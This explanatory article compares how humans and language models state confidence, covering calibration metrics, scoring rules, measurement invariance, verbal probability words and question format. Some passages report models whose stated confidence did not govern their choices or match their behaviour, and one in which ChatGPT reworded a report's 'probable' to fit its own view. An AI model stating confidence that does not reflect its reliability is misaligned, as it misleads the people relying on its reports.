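# Can Stated Confidence Mean the Same Thing for Humans and Different AI Models?

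## What does a stated confidence claim, and when do two claims match?

Stated confidence is an agent's report of how likely its answer or forecast is to be right. People give it in numbers ("90%") or in verbal probability expressions, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also give it when a user asks. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish these explicit reports from signals that an outside observer can extract from a model. One such signal is token confidence, which researchers compute from the probabilities the model assigns to the word pieces of its answer. People have no token confidence, so stated confidence is the natural measure to compare between people and models. How good that comparison is depends on how closely the claims in their reports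 match.

Suppose a doctor and two language models, A and B, diagnose the same 200 patients and state their confidence in each diagnosis. Each states 90% for 100 of the diagnoses and 60% for the other 100. At 90%, the doctor is right 75 times, Model A 90 times and Model B 80 times. At 60%, the doctor is right 45 times, Model A 60 times and Model B 30 times.

### Calibration and discrimination

A calibration curve shows the share of answers that are right at each level of stated confidence, for one agent on one set of questions. An agent is calibrated when that share matches the stated confidence, so that 80% of answers given at 80% confidence are right. Model A's curve matches its stated confidence exactly, while the doctor's share of right answers is 15 percentage points lower than the doctor's stated confidence.

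Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the share of right answers, and a negative value is underconfidence. The doctor's average confidence is 75% and the doctor is right on 120 of 200 patients, or 60%, which makes 15 points of overconfidence. An average can hide a lot, though. An agent that is 15 points too high at one level and 15 too low at another has zero overconfidence and a poor calibration curve. The expected calibration error (ECE) removes the cancelling by taking the size of each gap before averaging:

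ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |confidence_k − accuracy_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total number of answers. For Model B this gives ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 = 20 points. In real data, stated confidence takes many values, so analysts first sort the reports into bins, and the choice of bins somewhat affects the result.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates an agent's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever numbers the agent uses. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Model B gave 90% confidence to 80 of its 110 right answers and 60% to 70 of its 90 wrong ones. The right answer has higher confidence with probability 80/110 × 70/90 = 0.57, and the two tie with probability 0.37, so the AUROC is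 0.57 + 0.37/2, or about 0.75.

| | Right at "90%" | Right at "60%" | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 75% | 45% | 15 points | 15 points | 0.66 | 0.240 |
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| Model B | 80% | 30% | 20 points | 20 points | 0.75 | 0.235 |

Model B has the worst calibration of the three and the best discrimination. A clinic that takes the numbers at face value is better off with Model A, but Model B's confidence is the better guide to which of its own diagnoses need a second look. Steyvers and Peters point out that AUROC partly reflects skill at the task itself, which a measure called meta-d′ tries to correct for. Both columns are also noisy with samples of this size. A share of 75% from 100 cases has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance alone could produce the gap between the doctor's 75 and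 Model B's 80.

### Why a scoring rule can reward honesty

The last column of the table holds the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean of (c − o)², where c is the confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out how the score splits into two parts:

Brier = Σ (n_k / N) × (c_k − a_k)² + Σ (n_k / N) × a_k(1 − a_k)

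where a_k is the share of right answers in group k. The sum on the left measures miscalibration. The sum on the right, refinement, shrinks as the groups become nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The doctor's 0.240 consists of 0.0225 for miscalibration and 0.2175 for refinement, so most of the penalty comes from diagnoses that the doctor's confidence failed to sort.

A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p but states q expects a Brier score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p, so stating p gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from stating 70% and 0.25 from stating 90%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when the honest report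 is the forecaster's only best one, as it is here. Many reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between c and o, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from stating 70% and 0.30 from stating 100%, and would do best to exaggerate.

A proper scoring rule gives an agent a reason to report honestly only if the agent's reports respond to the score. Doctors mostly respond to other incentives. Steyvers and Peters note that apparent overconfidence or underconfidence in people can be the best policy once we consider how bad different mistakes would be. A doctor who fears a missed cancer more than a needless scan may state a higher chance of cancer than the evidence supports, and on a calibration curve that choice will look like an error of judgement.

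Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores for competing forecasters are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. Agents who rate their own answers don't meet this condition even when they answer the same questions, because "the doctor's diagnosis is right" and "Model A's diagnosis is right" are different events. Part of Model A's lead in the table comes from being right more often.

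### Calibrated and uninformative

Model A is right on 75% of the patients. If it stated 75% confidence in every diagnosis, its overconfidence and ECE would both be zero, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models fail, notes that an agent that always states the base rate q has a Brier score of q(1 − q). Here that is 0.1875, only a little worse than Model A's real score and much better than the doctor's. Yet nobody could use the stated confidence to tell which diagnosis to doubt. The equivalent in weather forecasting is the climatological forecast, the historical average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery describe it as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are too spread out to be of much use.

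*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics. On the 842 questions for which every signal was available, the models were right 28% of the time. The paper compared stated confidence, converted from five verbal labels, with the agreement among ten answers that the same model gave to the same question. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, because its calibrated values stayed near the base rate. But it had half the resolution (how far accuracy in the different confidence groups spreads around the overall average) and a worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147. A ranking by ECE alone would therefore have picked the less useful signal. Larger models may well do better, but this limitation of ECE is arithmetic and does not depend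 on model size.

### Why calibrated agents disagree

Two perfectly calibrated agents can state different confidence about the same case. Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain cough have pneumonia. A doctor who hears only the cough states 60%. A model also has the result of a blood test, which is high for half of these patients. Of the patients with a high result, 90% have pneumonia, and of the others, 30% do, which averages to 60%. For a patient with a high result, the doctor states 60% and the model states 90%, yet both are perfectly calibrated over all patients with this cough.

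Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, state this more generally. A forecast p is calibrated if the event happens with probability p when the forecast is p. They show that this holds exactly when p is the probability of the event given some body of information, which can be large or small. The base-rate agent is the extreme case, with no information about the individual patient. So a gap between 60% and 90% does not show that either agent has made a mistake, and the doctor would need evidence they don't have to move their number to match the model's.

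Equal numbers also don't imply equal evidence. In an example from Satopää and colleagues, a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin and flips it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees the flip should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. Two forecasters who both state 2/3 may have seen the same flip or separate flips of that coin, and their reports don't show which. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw separate ones.

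### Three senses of sameness

"The same confidence" can therefore mean three things. Two agents' reports have the same reading if the word or number stands for the same probability for both. They have the same accuracy if the claims made with that confidence are right equally often for both. They have the same role if they express the same kind of state in both agents, one that responds to evidence and guides the agent's later actions.

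Two speakers can match in reading, accuracy or role without matching in the other two. The doctor and Model B may share only a reading. Both use "90%" to mean nine chances in ten, but the doctor is right 75% of the time and Model B 80%, and Model B's number might be a stock phrase with no influence on anything else it produces. A doctor and a model could also share only their accuracy. Suppose the doctor uses "very likely" for about 80% and the model translates the phrase as 95%. Both are right in 85% of the cases where they use it, but the doctor has weighed the symptoms, while the model attaches the phrase to every common disease. Two doctors can share only a role if both treat when they feel sure enough and order tests when they don't, but one says "probably" at 60% and the other at 80%, so they are right at different rates when they say it.

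Role is the hardest of these to establish. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine what researchers claim when they ascribe a credence, or degree of belief, to a model. They argue that researchers generally mean it literally. A credence is a state that helps to explain behaviour, and the claim is that models have the same kind of state as people. In principle, that kind of state might exist in both neurons and silicon. But good calibration does not show that a model has credences, because the model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that a model's report is sampled at random from possible outputs, so a single "90%" is weak evidence of any underlying state. They acknowledge that a person's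 reports vary too. In both cases, many repeated answers are a better guide than one.

One can at least check whether an agent's stated confidence fits its choices. Ghosh and colleagues also offered their models a bet: one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one, and nothing for a pass. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so an agent that acts on a confidence of 90% should never pass. When the models stated a confidence of 90% or higher, they passed 26.8% of the time. Models this small may have mishandled the scoring instructions. Still, whatever the stated number expressed, it did not reliably determine whether they answered.

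Self-descriptions of other kinds show a similar gap. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models about their own habits, such as caution and wordiness, and had people rate the models' responses. The self-reports were highly consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. This shows that a consistent self-report can be a poor guide to behaviour, though the evidence is indirect because the questionnaire did not ask for confidence in particular answers.

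### When scores from different populations are comparable

Psychologists met this problem long before language models, when they compared questionnaire scores between countries. Their condition for a fair comparison is measurement invariance: the link between a person's answers and the underlying trait must not depend on the group the person belongs to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version, due to the psychometrician William Meredith. If X is the score, ξ the trait and g the group, then

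F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of scores. For stated confidence, X is the reported number and ξ the agent's underlying confidence. Two agents with the same underlying confidence should then give the same spread of reports, whether they are doctors or models.

Invariance comes in degrees, which are easiest to see if each report follows a straight line, X = α + λξ + noise, where X is stated confidence and ξ is underlying confidence. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, lists the usual tests. Configural invariance requires the same overall structure of traits and questions, metric invariance also requires the same slope λ, and scalar invariance requires the same intercept α as well. Suppose the doctor's reports match underlying confidence, so levels of 60 and 80 are reported as 60% and 80%. A model that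 adds ten points reports 70% and 90%. A twenty-point rise means the same from both, but their levels can't be compared directly. Another model, with half the slope and a higher intercept, reports 80% and 90%. Its rises can't be compared directly with the doctor's either, and only the order of its own reports remains meaningful. For answers in words or coarse steps, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) instead requires equal thresholds, the points at which a respondent moves from one answer to the next.

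AUROC depends only on the order of an agent's confidence reports, while ECE and the Brier score depend on their values. Recalibrating Model B by relabeling its 90% as 80% and its 60% as 30% lowers its ECE from 20 points to zero and its Brier score from 0.235 to 0.185, but leaves its AUROC unchanged. A higher confidence from one agent does not always deserve more trust than a lower confidence from another. The doctor is right only 75% of the time when reporting 90% confidence, so an 80% from a calibrated model deserves more trust.

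Invariance is hard to achieve even among people. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) report in *Measurement Invariance* that its strict forms rarely hold, and they describe a study in which soldiers' answers about traumatic stress before and after deployment were virtually impossible to compare. Some statisticians now settle for approximate invariance, which allows small differences between groups.

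People and models have differed considerably in how they answer questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. For one question about inventiveness, the trait of open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in human answers and 6% in the model's. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people. A tendency to favour one end of the scale, whatever the question, explained 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. The researchers could detect this tendency because the questionnaire also contains reversed questions, on which agreement counts against the trait. A request for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 has no such check, so a habit of choosing high numbers looks the same as high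 confidence.

Unlike personality, confidence can be checked against right and wrong answers, so same accuracy can be tested directly, without any theory of an inner trait. But even perfect invariance would not guarantee same accuracy. Suppose two agents have the same reporting habit. On easy questions, they are right 90% of the time and always state 90%. On hard questions, they are right half the time and state 90% in one case out of four. If 80% of an agent's questions are easy, 88% of its "90%" answers will be right, but if only 20% are easy, 70% will be. A calibration curve therefore describes an agent on a particular mix of questions, and a change in the mix can move the curve even when the agent reports exactly as before.

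## Do people and models give words like "likely" the same value?

Even people who work together can attach different probabilities to the same words, as American intelligence officers discovered in 1951. An official estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", and a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that produced it, what odds that meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

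### The human record

Kent and a colleague tried to standardize the vocabulary of probability. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but gave this up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. For their second table, they started with the numbers and matched a phrase to each: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%, with margins of 5 to 12 points. Kent wanted to reserve "possible", without a number, for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, though he knew that in ordinary speech it often means something below 40, 30 or 20%. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that the table gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning. Kent eventually gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

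Later studies found more agreement, at least between group averages. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), Mosteller and Youtz collected average values for 52 expressions from 20 studies, mostly of students, medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly, and Mosteller and Youtz thought these averages might support a common code. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller found almost identical medians for 12 expressions among physicians, medical students and other professionals.

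Individuals agree much less. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people in the United States to put numbers on 14 expressions. Each expression appeared in a sentence about what a named speaker believed, for example that it was likely her boss had two pets. Participants answered in multiples of 5 from 0 to 100. Two random participants gave an expression the same number only about 18% of the time. Someone who always chose the most popular number would have matched a random participant 28% of the time.

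The probability people attach to a phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability for a common event than for a rare one. Severity also matters when events are equally common, so people read "possible" as more likely when it refers to deafness than to insomnia. One explanation is that speakers often hedge to soften bad news, and listeners correct for it.

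### Giving readers the scale

Official scales try to remove this freedom by defining the terms numerically. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested lay readers in 24 countries and 17 languages. They took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

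In an earlier experiment, Budescu, Broomell and Por found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* that readers who had the official table of definitions still often departed from it. Printing the numerical range next to the word in the sentence worked better. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found in *Verbal probabilities* that people followed official guidelines less consistently for negative expressions such as "unlikely".

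Part of the trouble may be that committees usually choose the ranges themselves. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) instead derived the ranges from how people already understood the phrases, and the resulting scale communicated more effectively than the IPCC's. This suggests that a scale works best when readers have to change their interpretations little, which limits how far it can bring together groups whose interpretations differ widely.

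### How models read the words

Early language models barely distinguished between these words. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) paired a description of a scene with two versions of a conclusion, one with a fitting probability word and one with a word at least 40 percentage points off. People identified the fitting version about 90% of the time. Without further training, the small models GPT-2 and RoBERTa scored 46% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

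Two years later, Belem and colleagues gave their sentences about named speakers to ten newer models, and seven matched the human consensus better than the average participant did. Google's Gemini gave the same number as a randomly chosen person 25% of the time, while two people gave the same number 18% of the time. The models' answers also had a narrower spread than people's, partly because the researchers took each model's most probable answer. But GPT-4's answers still had a narrow spread when the researchers sampled them at random.

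Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They presented 11 expressions on their own, asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 for each, and repeated each question ten times. The instructions defined 0, 50 and 100 because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary tests. The models' averages put the expressions in the same order as Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people, and the values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were almost exactly what they should be.

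"Possible" produced the largest gap, with an average of about 51 for models and 37 for people. But Petridis and colleagues note that people's answers split between values near zero and values near fifty, so the human average describes few people, and the models' average is close to what one of the two groups would say. The human average is also uncertain, since Ulmer and colleagues cite 42%, with a range of 17% to 89%. The models disagreed with one another about "possible" more than about any other word.

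Pairs of opposites give another comparison. If "likely" and "unlikely" were mirror images, their values would add up to 100.

| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| impossible + certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| very unlikely + very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| improbable + probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| unlikely + likely | 95.7 | 85 |

People's sums fall short of 100 because most positive expressions are closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, as Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*. For example, values of 67 for "likely" and 18 for "unlikely" add up to 85. Models put both words higher than people do, so their sum for this pair is 11 points higher. Petridis and colleagues also looked for a larger shift in negative words and found an average difference of 2.1 points (median 0.9), which they call suggestive rather than established.

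Some of the upward shift could come from how the comparison was made. The human averages are from 1990 or earlier and combine studies with different instructions. Every model's prompt stated the midpoint of the scale, which may have encouraged symmetrical answers. The researchers also used only one wording of the question.

### Steadier answers, wider disagreement

In a second condition, Petridis and colleagues asked for a three- or four-sentence reason along with the number. Most models' repeated answers became more consistent, but the differences between models grew. To see how both can happen, suppose two models' answers for some word each vary between 30 and 50, with an average of 40. When asked for a reason, one model always gives "there is only weak evidence" and answers 30, while the other always gives "it could go either way" and answers 50. Each model's answers are now completely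 consistent, but the gap between their averages has grown from zero to 20 points.

This account is plausible, though the study did not test it directly. Writing a reason commits a model to one interpretation and to a number that fits it, but nothing in the request steers different models to the same interpretation. Some exceptions support this view. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 became less consistent on "possible", perhaps because they justified different senses of the word on different runs. Other exceptions were misunderstandings. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes gave "impossible" 50% for lack of context and once gave it 90% after reversing the scale. gpt-oss-20b once answered 1% for "almost certain" because it estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

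Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model used words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a fitting word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word represented. Each model did this 150 times. If the numbers are drawn evenly from the scale, answering 50 every time would give an average error of about 25 points. A model that uses only k different values also has an unavoidable error, which is smallest when those values sit in the middle of k equal bins. Each bin is 100/k points wide, and a random number is on average a quarter of that width from the middle, so the lowest possible average error is 25/k points.

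GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its minimum possible error was 1.7 points, and its actual error was 4.5. Four small models did worse than a constant answer of 50, and the researchers could not distinguish the results of one of them, Mistral-7B, from random pairings of numbers. The larger models thus appear to link words and numbers fairly consistently. They need not link them as people do, since a model that called 70% "unlikely" and translated "unlikely" back as 70% would have no error.

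### When the model has its own opinion

Words like "likely" are easier to interpret without context. Belem and colleagues also used trivia statements that were plainly true or false, and asked how sure the speaker was. Because the question is about the speaker's confidence, "likely" should get the same number whether or not the statement is true. The six models that had agreed best with people gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. On 400 further statements from school science, nine of the ten models showed a gap of about 6 to 17 points.

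The same thing happened in ordinary writing, when the researchers asked ChatGPT for headlines on two similarly worded reports that each called a conclusion "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but for the report that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote of a "possible link". Readers may well prefer the more cautious headline, but neither headline conveys the scientists' stated confidence.

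People also mix their knowledge of the world with the speaker's message when they give a word a higher value for common events. But the effect in this experiment was much smaller for people, whose agreement with the reference values fell by 0.9 percentage points on the trivia statements, compared with 4.3 for the models. Newer models may do better, but Petridis and colleagues could not have detected the problem because they tested the words without statements. If a model adjusts a doctor's "likely" to fit its own opinion before passing it on, a system that also counts the model's opinion will count that opinion twice.

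### Reading a word and using it

In the tests so far, models interpreted words that someone else chose. Petridis and colleagues infer from their results that a model's "unlikely" tends to convey a higher chance than a human reader will assume. That follows only if models mean the same probability when they write the word as when they read it. A model could translate "likely" as 70% in a test and still use it for answers that are right 95% or 40% of the time.

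Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested seven models on seven sets of questions. For each hedge a model used, they computed the share of its answers with that hedge that were right. These shares carried over fairly well to new questions from the same set, with an average calibration error of 8 points, but the error rose to 18 points on other sets. Differences in difficulty could explain part of that rise, but they less easily explain why the ranking of the hedges also changed. The average correlation between rankings on different sets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. It was also 0.21 for hedges used at least 100 times, so rare words don't explain the low figure. More accurate models used hedges more consistently.

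Social setting also affects hedging. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. The models' use of hedges varied widely, and so did how well those hedges matched whether the answers were right. People also hedge differently with a superior, but a listener usually knows the relationship and can allow for it.

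Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested how well human values for hedging expressions capture models' confidence. They combined earlier research into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings per expression. The table puts "very likely" at 85%, "likely" at 66% and "possible" at 46%. They told models to answer questions using expressions from the list, then scored each answer by the human value of its expression, or by the average if it contained several. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o on science questions, they did so better than two standard measures of uncertainty that require repeated sampling. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41 (chance is 0.5) because wrong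 answers tended to use slightly more confident words than right ones.

The researchers next learned a separate value for each expression from a model's own record, with a method they call VOCAL. Let c be the average value of the expressions in an answer, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. VOCAL looks for the values that minimise the average of

−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

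This penalises high values on wrong answers and low values on right ones. If an expression always appears alone and k of the n answers containing it are right, the total penalty is −k log c − (n − k) log(1 − c), which is smallest at c = k/n. So if 15 of 20 answers with "very likely" are right, the learned value is 0.75. In effect, VOCAL estimates how often a model is right when it uses a phrase, which concerns same accuracy rather than same reading.

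Such estimates are unstable for rare expressions, so VOCAL adds a second penalty, γ Σ W_ij (c_i − c_j)², which pulls the values of similar expressions together. Here W_ij is the similarity of two expressions and γ sets the strength of the pull. Duan and colleagues measure similarity by shared strings of three units. If these units are letters, which seems probable for such short phrases, the penalty wrongly pulls together the values of "likely" and "unlikely", which share most of their strings but have opposite meanings.

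The learned values raised GPT-4o's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.41 to about 0.6. The comparison with the human table for science questions is more striking but less reliable:

| Expression | Human table | Learned for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o probably used "likely" in very few of the 300 training questions and happened to get those wrong, which would explain why the last row implies that it is always wrong when it uses the word. The method also gave "very likely", "because" and "can" the same value, which suggests that the data contained little information about any of them. For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, "likely" received 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008, an order that no speaker's understanding of the words could produce.

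The instruction to hedge may be another source of noise. When asked how to trigger a sneeze without that instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the right answer, to look into sunlight, in all five samples. With the instruction, it gave the same answer but said it was "not completely confident". A hedge added on instruction may reveal little about how sure the model is. Even so, the learned values were not arbitrary. When Duan and colleagues fitted them on one model and applied them to another, the AUROC on science questions stayed between 0.60 and 0.72, so models share some habits.

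### How far the same reading goes

A single value per word is too simple for either people or models. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a hedged statement by a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities that different readers might take from it. Its two parameters, α and β, give an average of α/(α + β), and their sum is larger when readers agree more closely. The curve can therefore distinguish phrases with similar averages but different levels of agreement. For example, models in the study by Petridis and colleagues gave "possible" and "even chance" nearly the same average, but "even chance" has one accepted meaning and "possible" has several. However, Yeh and colleagues used language models as the readers when they built their dictionary of hedges, so its curves show how models read the phrases and may understate how much people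 differ.

People and models agree most closely on the average values of these words. In a neutral sentence, a capable model's value for "likely" or "unlikely" predicts the typical human reading at least as well as one person's value does. That is a modest standard because two people often disagree, and the agreement weakens when the model has its own estimate of whether the statement is true. "Possible" has no common value. When a model uses "likely" about its own answer, the human value of the word is only a starting guess, and the model's track record on similar questions should override it.

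## How much does the way of asking change the answer?

A track record is a good guide only if the next report is given in response to the same kind of question as the earlier ones. A person can look well calibrated on one form of a question and badly overconfident on another, even if both are about the same belief.

### One belief, three questions

Suppose someone has a vague idea of how many people live in Burma. A researcher can ask about it in three ways. In the full-range format, the person reads a statement, such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants", and gives the chance that it is true, from 0 to 100%. In the half-range format, they choose between "more" and "fewer" and give the chance that they are right, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. In the interval format, they give the smallest range that they are 90% sure contains the true number.

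A consistent person would express the same belief in every format. Someone who gives the statement a 30% chance should choose "fewer" with 70% confidence, and their 90% interval should leave a 5% chance on each side. In practice, the formats produce very different results. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) found little general overconfidence with two-choice questions and pronounced overconfidence with intervals. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) describes the same pattern in earlier data, with slight overconfidence in the full-range format. It also reports that when people give ranges they are 100% sure of, often only about 40% of the true values fall inside.

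Moore and Healy's *The Trouble with Overconfidence* puts the hit rate for 90% intervals, meaning the share that contain the true value, below 50%. In the experiment in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, average hit rates were about 30 to 35%. By these figures, people's 90% intervals are overconfident by 40 to 60 percentage points.

Different formats usually come with different questions, which could explain part of the gap. Hansson and colleagues ruled this out by using the same intervals twice. Twenty students each produced 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another twenty students then read these intervals as statements and gave the probability that each was true. The judges were overconfident by about 10 points, significantly less than the students who had produced the intervals. When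 the judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) also reports two experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged intervals instead of producing them.

### Why intervals come out too narrow

Hansson and colleagues attribute the effect to what they call naïve sampling, an account that *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) later developed. To estimate Burma's population, a person recalls a few similar cases, perhaps other Asian countries, and treats them as if they represented all such countries. Even if recall is unbiased, a small sample gives a fair estimate of a proportion but a poor estimate of a range.

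Suppose the person recalls n countries and offers the range from the smallest to the largest as a 100% interval. If Burma is like a random draw from the same group, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order of size. It falls outside the range in two of them, when it is the smallest or the largest of all, so

hit rate = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

With three remembered countries the hit rate is 50%, and with seven it is 75%. A simulation by Hansson and colleagues using real population figures also gave about 50% for samples of three. If a second person, who recalls other countries, judges the same interval, on average about half of those countries will lie inside it. The second person will therefore say about 50%, which is correct.

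The theory also fits the experiment's finding that students gave wider intervals when they had to be surer. They evidently used some knowledge of how populations vary, but not enough. But the simulation predicted almost no overconfidence for the judges, who showed 10 points of it. Hansson and colleagues suggest that judges and producers may have recalled some of the same countries, since the format effect would vanish if they recalled exactly the same ones. The 40% hit rate for "100%" intervals is also lower than the formula gives for three remembered cases. It seems unlikely that people recall so few cases, so something else probably narrows their intervals too.

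If judging a given interval is easier than producing one, researchers can ask for judgments instead. In a dissertation on overconfidence, Haran divided the whole range of possible values into intervals and asked for the probability of each. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it.

### Total scores and round numbers

Moore and Healy separate excessive certainty about an answer from overestimation of one's own performance, such as a test score. A person can show one without the other on the same test. Someone who rates 50 answers at 80% on average should expect to get 40 right. But if we ask for a total, the same person may remember how they usually score on such tests and say 34. If 34 is the true score, the ratings are overconfident by 12 percentage points, even though the estimate of the total is right.

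Rounding has a smaller effect. The judges in the interval experiment had to answer in steps of ten, which moves a report by at most five points. These errors largely cancel, except at the ends of the scale, where everyone who is at least 95% sure writes 100%. A calibrated person who rounds this way will still be right at least 95% of the time when they write 100%. Errors can be much larger if an agent gives the same default number on most questions, regardless of the case.

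### The values models choose

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested how the design of a confidence scale affects the confidence that models state. The six main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. They answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. They also answered the 1,319 problems of the GSM8K test set and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. After each answer, the model stated its confidence as a whole number between two bounds. The prompt defined the lower bound as "no confidence at all" and the upper bound as "absolute certainty".

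On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its reports.

| Model | Commonest value | Share of reports | Right at that value | Share of three commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% |
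| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% |

Rounding cannot explain gaps this large. A calibrated model that rounded to the nearest five would be right at least 97.5% of the time when its stated confidence was 100, but Gemini was right 79% of the time and Qwen3-30B 71%.

Dai and Wang's accuracy figures may be unreliable. They report that GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, although GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark in 2023. For all six models, accuracy at the most common confidence value also falls by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K and by another four to TruthfulQA, which is oddly regular for real data. If the scoring marked some right answers wrong, the models would look more overconfident than they were. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found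 that a scorer that read only the first character of each reply cut small models' apparent accuracy by 72 to 88% when the prompt asked them to reason before answering. Dai and Wang's finding that stated confidence clusters on a few values is more secure, because it doesn't depend on the scoring.

### Does a scale from 0 to 20 help?

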